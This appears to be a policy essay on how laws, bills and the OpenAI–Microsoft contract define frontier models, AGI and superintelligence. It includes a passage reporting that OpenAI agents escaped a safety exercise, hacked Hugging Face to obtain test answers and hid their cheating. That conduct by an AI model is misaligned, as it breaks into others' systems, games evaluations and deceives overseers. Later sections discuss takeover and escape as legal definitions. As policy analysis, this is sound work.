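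A law that covers everything a large laboratory does avoids several of the hard cases. Nobody has to decide whether a model the laboratory distills from another counts as new, and a model that improves with more computing when it is used needs no separate rule. Such a law does much less about a small company that removes the safeguards from someone else's model, and it could miss a small laboratory that builds a powerful model of its own, as Mistral was doing in 2023.

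SB 53 and the RAISE Act use compute to identify frontier developers and revenue to identify the large ones, which have heavier duties. But revenue is a poor guide to what a laboratory can build. A laboratory that had raised billions from investors but sold nothing could train a model using more than 10^26 operations and still avoid the heavier duties.

Federal proposals in 2026 made more use of financial thresholds. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft Great American AI Act would add a revenue threshold even for ordinary "frontier developers". The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have licensed reviewers assess the risk plans of a "very large frontier developer". According to PolicyRisk's summary of a House bill, the thresholds for that category are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending. For a "large" developer,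 they are $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. Spending is a closer measure of what a laboratory can build, but a developer must meet both thresholds, so a well-funded laboratory with almost no sales would fall outside both categories.

A federal definition could replace state definitions. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that President Trump's policy framework calls for overriding state laws on AI development.

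### What the numbers settle and what they hide

California and New York define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. This definition resolves most of the dispute over the terms "foundation model" and "frontier AI", at least in American law, because the two terms now have a fixed relationship and a developer can usually tell whether a model exceeds the threshold.

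The definitions still contain some disputed words. California defines a foundation model as one trained on a "broad" data set and "designed for generality of output". A drug-discovery model that can design poisons would therefore not qualify, however much compute was used to train it. The EU guidelines likewise exclude a model that only transcribes speech, even if it was trained with ten times the lower compute threshold. France's 2022 draft would have included such a model.

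A precise threshold can also make a policy choice look like a technical finding. The Commission changed its proposed lower threshold after deciding that the small models among its examples came from academic and non-profit researchers, whom it did not consider representative of the developers the Act should cover. One of its examples, with 3.8 billion parameters, falls below the threshold it chose, while another with 600 million is above it because its developer used far more text.

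Numerical thresholds also obscure an older disagreement about whether "frontier" refers to a model's rank or its danger. A fixed threshold measures neither, and when to change it depends on which meaning officials use. If they mean the most advanced models, they should raise the threshold as more models pass it, but they have much less reason to raise it if they mean models that could cause a catastrophe. A model that can help someone make a pathogen does not become safer when a competitor releases a better one.

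The EU defines the category by how a model ranks against others, and the Commission says it does not understand "high-impact capabilities" as a fixed level. California's act also points toward a relative definition. It requires the Department of Technology to review the definition so that "frontier model" applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", although the act's stated concern is catastrophic risk. The word "frontier" could therefore affect the threshold, because companies could cite it to argue for a higher one. The department's first review is due by 1 January 2027.

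## "Artificial general intelligence" in contracts and law

"Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) refers to a point that developers are trying to reach, at which a machine could match people across most mental tasks. The term differs from "frontier model", which always applies to some model because one is always the most advanced. Developers disagree about what counts as AGI, but a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft depended on it for almost seven years.

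### Four definitions of AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Nursing, plumbing and warehouse work are economically valuable, so a system confined to a computer might not meet this definition even if it outperformed every lawyer and programmer.

*Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, ranks AI systems by how well they perform a wide range of mental tasks, including learning new skills, but excludes physical work. An "emerging" AGI equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. A "competent" one does at least as well as the median skilled adult, and higher levels require it to beat 90 per cent, 99 per cent and then all skilled adults. Morris and colleagues classed ChatGPT as an emerging AGI, but thought the competent level was closer to what most people had meant by the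 term.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and his co-authors, sets the standard for AGI at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It tests ten broad abilities drawn from a psychological theory of human intelligence, such as mathematics, visual processing and working memory, each worth a tenth of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 57 per cent. Both got zero for storing new long-term memories.

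Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind and helped write *Levels of AGI*, uses "Minimal AGI" to mean an artificial agent that can do the kinds of mental tasks people can typically do. A model could prove a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades and still not meet this definition if it failed at tasks most people find easy.

| Definition | Standard of comparison | Are the leading models of December 2026 AGI? |
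|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | No |
| DeepMind's levels | Skilled adults, on mental tasks | Yes at the "emerging" level, arguable at the "competent" level |
| Hendrycks's score | A well-educated adult, on ten abilities | Partly, and probably short of 100 per cent |
| Legg's Minimal AGI | What people can typically do | Not yet, judging by Legg's own forecast |

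The "competent" level is the hardest to judge. METR, a research group that tests AI models, reported that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, November 2026). But Epoch AI found that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task taken from its own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026). Epoch's researchers are probably better at that work than the median skilled adult, so the result is stronger evidence that models haven't reached the next level up than that they haven't reached "competent".

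Legg evidently thinks Minimal AGI has not arrived. He put the chance of it arriving before 2028 at over 50 per cent, and provisionally at 65 per cent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026).

Whether an improvement brings a model closer to AGI depends on the definition. A model that remembered what it learned on the job could gain up to ten points on Hendrycks's score and would be closer to Minimal AGI. It still couldn't do physical work such as unloading a lorry, but that matters only under OpenAI's definition.

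### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit that wanted to build AGI for everyone's benefit. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* recounts that OpenAI needed far more money than donors would give, so in 2019 it set up a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft in exchange for access to its technology. OpenAI announced at the time that it would license only its "pre-AGI technologies", so Microsoft could earn money from what OpenAI built before AGI but would have no claim on AGI itself.

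OpenAI's board had the power to decide when the company had reached AGI. According to the company's description of its structure, which Fortune (2024) quoted, an AGI system would be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". Fortune noted that the board had changed greatly since November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. By mid-2024 Altman was back and had a seat on the board. The same system might have counted as AGI under the old board but not the new one, or the reverse.

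The contract's definition became public only in 2026, when the 36-page agreement appeared as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. The agreement defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), which is almost identical to the charter's wording. That wording suited a mission statement, but a court would have had trouble applying it because "most" work could refer to the number of jobs or to wages, and "humans" could mean average workers or the best ones.

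A later agreement, signed in 2023, defined AGI by profit instead. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes December 2024 reporting on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. Under the agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in total.

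An accountant could at least begin to apply this test, but it has little to do with general intelligence. A system that earned the money by placing advertisements might pass, and one that could do almost any job might fail if competition kept its price low. The figure makes more sense as protection for investors. Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a target return of $92 billion on its OpenAI investments, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). Under the profit test, Microsoft would have lost its rights to new systems at roughly the point when OpenAI could pay that return.

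Microsoft still had reason to worry, because it had built its Copilot products on OpenAI's models. It had access to the technology through 2030, and *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation* (Holmes, Palazzolo and Efrati) describes a decision by OpenAI's board that the company had reached AGI as the only risk to that access.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, so OpenAI's board would no longer have the final decision. OpenAI (2025) published a summary of the new terms. A declaration would also have fewer consequences, because Microsoft kept its rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. Verification would still have ended Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, its exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and the exclusive right of its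 cloud service, Azure, to offer OpenAI's models to other software developers. Microsoft would also have lost access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which it would otherwise have kept through 2030.

Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before OpenAI declared AGI, its models would be subject to limits on computing power. The companies thus used the same measure that legislators had chosen for frontier models.

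Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft published the panel's membership or criteria, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless*. The article also noted that leaders of both companies had recently dismissed the term "AGI" in public as "pointless" or "nonsensical". In February 2026, the companies said in a joint statement that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged.

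Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft replaced the arrangement. Under the terms that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence to models and products through 2032. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Decoder also reported that it was gone.

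The companies based the clause first on a description of AGI, then on a sum of money, then on a panel of experts, and finally on dates. Their interests explain most of these changes. Microsoft wanted access it could rely on, and OpenAI wanted to sell its products through other cloud companies, which the 2026 terms allow. But while the term was in the contract, it let OpenAI's board cut Microsoft off from new technology by deciding that it was AGI. An ordinary licence with an expiry date would not have given the board that power, which OpenAI apparently never used.

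### AGI in government and UN documents

Public bodies have mostly used the term when making plans or recommendations. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI before China. The commission described AGI as able to surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. This standard is much higher than those in the four definitions above, except for the top of DeepMind's scale, and is close to what others call superintelligence.

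Congress used the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in the National Defense Authorization Act for the 2026 fiscal year, the annual law that sets US defence policy. Section 1535 required the Defense Department to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 2026. The committee is to study technologies that could lead to AGI, consider what rivals are doing, and propose how the department should evaluate, adopt and control systems more advanced than today's. It must report to Congress by the end of January 2027. The section puts no duties on the companies that might build AGI.

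The most ambitious proposals came from an expert panel convened by the Council of Presidents of the United Nations General Assembly. The Council consists of former Assembly presidents and has no power to commit the Assembly to the proposals. The futurist Jerome Glenn led the panel, which included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Its 2025 report, *Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, asked the Assembly to hold a special session on AGI. It also proposed a global observatory to monitor progress towards AGI, a system for certifying that AGI is secure and trustworthy, a UN framework convention, and a study of whether to create a UN agency.

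An observatory could follow several definitions at once and report on each, but a certification scheme would need a single definition to determine which products require a certificate.

### Why few binding rules depend on AGI

No duty in the EU's AI Act or in the California and New York laws on frontier models depends on whether a system is AGI. Legislators could borrow an existing definition, but most were meant to set a goal for researchers or to measure progress towards it. *Concepts in advanced AI governance* distinguishes definitions that help people build AI from those that help them study or regulate it, and finds that a definition based on what a system can do or how it affects society usually serves regulators better.

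Timing is also a problem, because a duty that begins once a company has built AGI comes too late to make its development safer. The duty could begin when the company tries to build AGI, but the company might then describe its goal in other words. A compute threshold applies regardless of the company's stated goal.

AGI is also a measure of breadth, and a system can become dangerous before it becomes broad. On Hendrycks's scale, a model could get no points for hearing or long-term memory and still know enough biology to help someone make a pathogen. A legislator worried about pathogens would do better to regulate that ability than AGI.

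Leaving the term undefined would not help. *Concepts in advanced AI governance* notes that courts in many countries give a statute's words their ordinary meaning, which may differ from what experts had in mind. Films and company announcements have done much to shape the ordinary meaning of "AGI". Developers also have an incentive to exploit any ambiguity, since claiming to be close to AGI may attract investors, while admitting they had reached it would subject them to regulation.

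### The argument that AGI is a harmful category

Some critics would drop the term "AGI" from policy altogether. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues make the most detailed argument in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025). They describe six "traps" that make it harder to choose good goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each one worse. They address researchers more than governments, but much of their argument also applies to a ministry choosing what to fund or regulate.

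Blili-Hamelin and colleagues first argue that the term "AGI" creates an illusion of consensus. Because the term is familiar, people assume they agree about what it means and whether it is worth building. Arguments about the meaning of "privacy" and "fairness" can be useful, they say, because they bring conflicting values into the open, whereas "AGI" tends to hide the conflict. OpenAI's two definitions support this argument. The public one was about outperforming people at work, and the one reported in 2024 was about profit.

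Vague goals lead to bad science. If nobody has said exactly what would count as general intelligence, almost any good result can pass as progress towards it, and no result can refute a claim of progress. Officials then have to base decisions on claims they cannot check.

Definitions of AGI also contain value judgements that look technical. Defining it by "economically valuable work" assumes that paid work is what matters, and makes it unclear whether caring for one's own children or parents counts. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think such choices are political and should be debated openly.

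"Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research" uses "goal lottery" for cases where money or luck determines what a field pursues more than merit does. Neural networks flourished in the 2010s partly because suitable chips happened to be available. Researchers chase top scores on popular benchmarks because that helps their careers, even when those scores are poor predictors of how a system will perform in use. An economic definition of AGI likewise suits companies that need revenue.

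"Generality debt" is the habit of putting off decisions about what a tool is for by promising that it will do everything. One list of what researchers mean by generality has eight entries, including the variety of tasks, the variety of data and performance on unfamiliar problems. Engineers normally test a product under the conditions in which people will use it, but nobody can do this for a system meant to work in any environment.

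Finally, they argue that AGI excludes people from deciding what it should be. A technology that is supposed to do everything affects everyone, but a few companies with enough computing power make that decision. Specialists in medicine or education hear that a general system will replace them, often from people who have not consulted them.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues conclude that researchers should pursue many specific goals and give more people a say in choosing them. In a Tech Policy Press article aimed at policymakers, one co-author called AGI a thought exercise that distracts from better-defined goals. The article cites a poll by AAAI, an association of AI researchers, in which 77 per cent preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly. The poll is evidence of what researchers think their field should work on, not that the term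 has led any government into a mistake.

The argument about consensus is the strongest of the six. The others describe real problems, but there is little evidence that the word "AGI" makes them worse. Benchmark chasing, expensive computing and the neglect of outside experts would continue if companies said they were building "very capable models" instead. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that these problems exist throughout AI research, and they do not compare projects that use the term with similar ones that avoid it.

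Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, called AGI "a meaningless concept, an emperor with no clothes" in an earlier work quoted by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues. *Artificial General Intelligence: The illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance*, his 2025 article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, addresses the concept's effect on regulation. Malone, who wrote about the article for Georgia Tech, describes Mueller as arguing roughly that AI cannot survive or act in the physical world on its own, so fears of a machine taking over are misplaced. On this view, governments do not need one giant AI law and should write rules for particular fields, with doctors regulating medical AI and lawyers handling copyright.

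Software without a body can do a lot of damage, for instance by breaking into the computers that run a hospital. It can also pay or persuade people to act for it. So even if Mueller is right that AI depends on people and machines in the physical world, that does not show that specialised rules are enough.

### The case for a word

Supporters of a general category can point to the EU's AI Act. It began with rules for particular uses, much as Mueller would prefer, but legislators later had to add a category for general models. A medical regulator can decide whether a chatbot gives safe advice about drugs, but it has no reason to ask whether the same model can also write malicious software.

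Governments also have to start early. *Concepts in advanced AI governance* describes the Collingridge dilemma, in which people at first know too little about a new technology to regulate it well, but may find it hard to change once they know more. A term like "AGI" lets officials start planning before the details are clear, and several of the largest developers already use it for their goal.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider whether a better definition would solve the problem. They give the example of DeepMind's levels of AGI, to which regulators could attach specific risks, much as engineers do with levels of automation in cars. They admit that they cannot rule this out, but they argue that people want AGI as a goal because it unites the whole field, which conflicts with having many goals. They also argue that "intelligence" and "generality" will encourage hype however carefully researchers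 define them.

The first part of that reply is weaker against governments than against researchers. A health ministry plans for a pandemic without wanting one, and a defence ministry can study AGI without making it a national goal. The danger of hype is more serious. The US commission that wanted a Manhattan Project defined AGI as something better than the best human minds at everything, which made it sound like a prize that no country could risk losing.

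The argument for having a term also doesn't fully justify choosing "AGI". "General-purpose AI model" already covers systems with many uses, without requiring anyone to compare them with people. "AGI" is more useful for questions that involve that comparison, such as what happens to wages or to military command when machines can do most of the thinking. For those questions, officials can say which definition they mean and easily change it later.

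*The Wicked Nature of AGI* (Doker, 2025) treats AGI as a "wicked problem", a term from planning theory for problems that people cannot define conclusively. If that is right, legislators who wait for an agreed definition of AGI will wait indefinitely. The Defense Department's committee can write its report without one, but the UN panel's proposed convention would need at least a working definition before states could sign it.

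## "Superintelligence" as something to ban

Superintelligence usually means AI that would far surpass people at mental work, whereas AGI would roughly match them. In October 2025, a group of scientists and public figures called for a ban on superintelligence, and legislators in Washington and London have since tried to write one that a court could enforce.

### The established meaning

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under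 control.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the modern term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which defines it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This excludes a chess program, which excels at only one thing, and a system that only equals a competent adult at everything. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) similarly describes superintelligence as theoretical AI that would surpass even AGI.

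Neither Good's definition of superintelligence nor Bostrom's mentions danger, and a system could meet either one while doing exactly what its owners wanted. People who want a ban doubt that anyone knows how to build such a system.

### From a pause to a prohibition

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which had published the 2015 letter on autonomous weapons, organised another open letter calling on laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The letter used one product as its threshold for danger and defined the pause in months, and both choices soon became outdated. No large laboratory paused, and many cheap models now outperform GPT-4. That May, researchers and AI executives signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war but did not call for any particular law.

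The Future of Life Institute's next statement, given in full in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, is a single sentence. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. The sentence doesn't define superintelligence. The statement's preface, which the blogger thezvi reproduces in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" and notes that many leading companies say they want to build it.

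Targeting superintelligence had several practical advantages over calling for a pause. People who rely on chatbots at work could sign, because the organisers praised AI tools and objected only to superintelligence. Companies that had announced superintelligence as their goal could hardly call it imaginary. And the prohibition would not lapse on a fixed date. But the statement does not say who would judge whether scientists agreed, or how much public support would be enough. A legislature that adopted the two conditions would have to answer these questions, which campaigners can leave open.

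People with little else in common signed the call to ban superintelligence. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, Steve Bannon, who had advised President Trump, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. The Future of Life Institute has since counted 71,390 signatures. Signing did not commit anyone to a regulator, a budget or a penalty, so the range of signatories shows broad agreement on the aim but is much weaker evidence of support for any particular law.

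### The word in two American bills

Three weeks before the statement appeared, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had introduced a bill that used the word "superintelligence". The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would require the Energy Department to test advanced AI systems, and developers that refused to take part would pay at least $1 million a day. The bill treats superintelligence as something to study. The department would help Congress judge whether AI systems could reach it, and would propose ways to prevent or manage it, "including potential nationalization".

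Congress Docket, a website that summarises legislation, paraphrases the bill's definition of superintelligence as including long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance. A program that only answered questions might therefore fall outside it, however good the answers were. But the duties apply to any system trained with more than 10^26 operations, so even if the definition is vague, no company would pay a fine for misjudging whether its model was superintelligent.

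Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, first used the campaign's language in a March draft bill that would have stopped the construction of new AI data centres (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026). The draft quoted both the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement among its reasons. In September, Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, targeted superintelligence itself.

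*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's official summary, sets out a ban on developing or deploying superintelligence, a pause on other advanced AI until a new federal agency has written safety rules, and a policy of seeking similar bans abroad. The ban on superintelligence is permanent, unlike the prohibition in the 2025 statement. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolution. What the definition of superintelligence covers matters a great deal because the penalties are so severe.

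### "Match or exceed"

The summary gives two definitions, and a system needs to meet only one. The first covers AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" in "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so.

This standard is much lower than the one in the statement's preface, which describes AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all" tasks. Here, AI only has to match humans on a "broad range" of tasks. AGI would clearly qualify, and even Shane Legg's "Minimal AGI" would be illegal as soon as a company built it, although neither Good nor Bostrom would have called it superintelligent.

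The definition may cover models already on sale, depending on which humans they have to match. The leading models fall short of Epoch AI's researchers, but they are better than an average adult at translating, programming, summarising contracts and solving mathematical problems. They are still poor at remembering what they learn on the job, but the summary doesn't require a system to be good at everything. A prosecutor could reasonably argue that these models are already superintelligent under the bill.

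Press reports described a stricter test. The Associated Press, in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), reported that the bill defined superintelligence as a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", and Roll Call also used "exceeds". Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, paraphrased the bill as covering a system that beats human performance in *most* domains or tasks. The sponsors issued their summary with the announcement on 3 September and unveiled the bill on 23 September, so they may have tightened the wording. Reporters may also have shortened "match or exceed" because people expect superintelligence to exceed human ability.

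Changing the definition's verb to "exceeds" would exclude a system that only equalled people. But AI abilities are so uneven that a system able to match people in every field would far exceed them in many, as today's models already do in some. Changing "a broad range" to "most" would therefore probably exempt more existing models than changing the verb.

Without the clause about easy modification, a laboratory could evade the ban by building a superintelligence and switching off part of it before an inspection. The clause also makes developers responsible for changes they have not made. Someone who publishes a model's parameters cannot know what others will get the model to do next year with better tools or a little more training.

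### Disempowerment and "precursor characteristics"

The other definition covers AI that can plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", for example by "overthrowing or undermining" the American government. This is closer to what the sponsors fear, and it doesn't depend on a comparison with people. A system that was very bad at poetry and law could still meet the definition through its skills in hacking and biology alone.

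Nobody can directly test whether a system could disempower humanity, so evaluators would have to measure its lesser abilities, such as breaking into networks or copying itself to new computers, and estimate whether these would together enable a takeover. The word "undermining" is also ambiguous. Overthrowing a government is fairly easy to recognise, but a program that spreads false claims about an election could be said to undermine one. A court would probably read the word narrowly, because it appears as an example of disempowering humanity.

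The bill would also ban systems well short of superintelligence. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article opposing the bill in the libertarian magazine Reason, quotes the bill's definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such characteristics and would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays any of them. Its criminal penalties would extend to people who break the rules recklessly.

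The first capacity on the list is to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The list also includes hacking into computers. Roll Call reports that it covers deceiving humans, modifying the system's own functions and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons as well. Taken literally, the capacity to deceive would cover almost any modern chatbot, because a chatbot can bluff at poker if a user asks it to.

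Reason points out that the sponsors' own press release attributes two of the listed traits to today's models, describing them as able to hack into computers and to "automate research to build smarter AI". Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) recounts the incident that helped prompt the bill, in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped from a safety exercise, broke into the AI company Hugging Face to find the answers to their assignment, and tried to hide their cheating. Those agents could hack and deceive, so the bill would make it a crime to possess them.

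The sponsors may well want this result. They think the leading models are already dangerous. In their summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that a company could sometimes repair a model and keep it. Casar also denied that the bill would pause all AI. But the pause covers systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, according to Stan. That is the EU's threshold for its strictest duties, and Meta passed it in 2024. Most of the bill's immediate effect would come from this number and the list of precursors, and very little from the definition of superintelligence.

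Sanders's earlier proposals suggest why the September bill is broad. The March bill, which came before Sanders made superintelligence the thing to ban, would have slowed AI development by stopping construction. The September bill's breadth is consistent with that aim and can be explained without the term "superintelligence".

### Two British definitions

On 8 September 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour member of the British Parliament, presented the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, drafted by ControlAI, a non-profit organisation that warns of extinction from superintelligent AI. The bill defines a superintelligence, without reference to human intelligence, as an AI system that can seriously damage British security because of its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". Those authorities are the armed forces, the government,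 the intelligence services and the police.

This definition deals with power and largely ignores breadth, so it gives different answers from the American one.

| System | Bostrom's meaning | Sanders-Casar summary: comparison with people | Sanders-Casar summary: disempowerment | British bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models of December 2026 | No | Arguable | Probably not | Arguable |
| Minimal AGI | No | Yes | Depends on its skills | Depends on its skills |
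| A hacking system that could disable army and police networks but does little else | No | No | Arguable | Yes |
| A system far beyond people in every field, under its owner's control | Yes | Yes | Probably | Probably |

The word "circumvent" makes it unclear whether the British bill covers the leading models. A program that gets past a police force's computer security has in some sense circumvented the police, so coverage would then depend on whether the program could do serious damage to the country.

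ControlAI also supports a narrower definition. Its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes a proposal to amend another bill to define superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". A system would need all three abilities. ControlAI says this could be the first definition of superintelligence in any law.

The British bill handles precursors more carefully than the American one. It lists four "precursor skills": cyberattack, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology. A company could keep a model that had one of these skills, but work designed to improve the skill materially would count as helping to develop superintelligence, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. Good intentions would be no defence, so a company that trained a model to break into networks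 in order to repair them might be committing a crime.

The bill has little chance of becoming law because it is a private member's bill without government support (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). In January 2026, an answer in the House of Lords had described both the definition of superintelligence and its feasibility as matters of "ongoing debate" (Westminster Brief, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). By September, the government had declined to back a ban but was exploring narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). The unsettled definition gave ministers a respectable reason to wait, though a government that wanted AI investment might also have refused a precisely defined ban.

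The word has also reached state legislatures in the United States. A July memo from the North Dakota Legislative Council (2026) lists artificial superintelligence as the last of three stages of AI, after narrow AI and AGI. The memo is background for a committee and has no regulatory effect.

### The coalition for a ban

Some of the bill's supporters work at the companies it would restrain. Fortune quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying that superintelligence could turn out extremely well or extremely badly and that people "shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was not speaking for the company, called existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. Both referred to superintelligence when endorsing the bill, so the name at least matched their concerns.

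Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar deserved credit for "taking superintelligence seriously", but he preferred "a more measured approach" than their bill. He had earlier called for an enforceable deal between the American and Chinese presidents. Some people in the technology industry likewise objected to a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement.

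The bill had no Republican sponsor comparable to Hawley and was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Bannon had signed the 2025 statement and spoke at the same September conference as Sanders, but agreeing that nobody should build superintelligence yet does not mean supporting a new federal department. On the day of the announcement, two other members of Congress introduced a Stop Rogue AI Act with voluntary guidelines for companies that use AI agents, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site.

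ControlAI has built a broader coalition in Britain. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* reports that about three policy advisers, starting with no contacts in December 2024, won the support of 125 parliamentarians from several parties in sixteen months. They signed a statement that named superintelligence as a security risk and called for binding regulation. In January 2026, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath opened a Lords debate on an international moratorium by thanking ControlAI for its help (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

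These results came from briefing politicians as well as from using the word "superintelligence", and nobody has compared them with a campaign that briefed as many politicians but used the term "advanced AI". The statement also asked for regulation, which is easier to support than a ban.

Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, thinks the coalition could include governments. Browne (2026) argues that no state has an interest in a technology that nobody can control and that would end every state's sovereignty, so all states should in principle be able to agree to ban it. This is persuasive for governments that accept the premise, but a government that expects to control superintelligence, or fears that a rival will, has a reason to build it first. Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", though by then he was using the word as a new name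 for AI in general.

### Whether a vivid name helps when the line is hard to draw

Supporters of the term "superintelligence" can point out that bans often begin with an aim and are defined later. The states that banned cluster munitions started with the phrase "unacceptable harm", which was no easier to apply than "superintelligence", and replaced it with a precise definition. Having a name also helps officials understand what the technical rules are for. Without one, a limit of 10^25 operations looks like an arbitrary restriction on computing, and companies can persuade officials to raise it every year.

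Cluster munitions are an imperfect comparison because negotiators could examine those weapons and argue over particular models, while nobody has a superintelligence to examine. "Killer robots" are a closer precedent. Governments could condemn them while keeping the Harpy, a loitering munition, because the term referred to future weapons. Similarly, an AI laboratory could support a ban on superintelligence and keep selling all its current products.

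Drafters can prevent this by setting the threshold closer to current AI capabilities, as Sanders and Casar did with their precursors, but then the bill no longer matches its title. People who signed a statement against AI that outperforms everyone at nearly everything were not agreeing to ban a model because it can deceive someone. Reason based its attack on this mismatch. American courts can also strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids. That is a serious risk for a law whose 20-year sentence depends on the phrase "a broad range of domains or tasks".

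Legislators can also regulate dangerous models without deciding what superintelligence is. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described three "serious frontier AI bills" before Congress in early December. Under each, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would evaluate advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. One bill has a Republican among its sponsors. A year of AI systems breaking into other people's computers made such bills easier to propose, and campaigning against superintelligence may have helped too.

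Casar has meanwhile moved to a different target, recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. In November he posted "Ban RSI". He told an interviewer that a "skinny bill" against it might win Republican votes, Reason reports. RSI is the process behind Good's intelligence explosion, and as a target for a ban it has the advantage of being partly under way. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's role in the research.

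"Recursive self-improvement" also needs a definition, but the Sanders-Casar bill uses the term once without giving one. The ControlAI bill comes closer by banning AI research that AI systems carry out "to a substantial extent" with "material autonomy". A system has that autonomy if it shapes the aims or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved them before each important stage. The bill's definition of precursor skills disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but the bill has no such rule for research. A laboratory might therefore comply by having an employee approve each stage of a project that the AI had planned.

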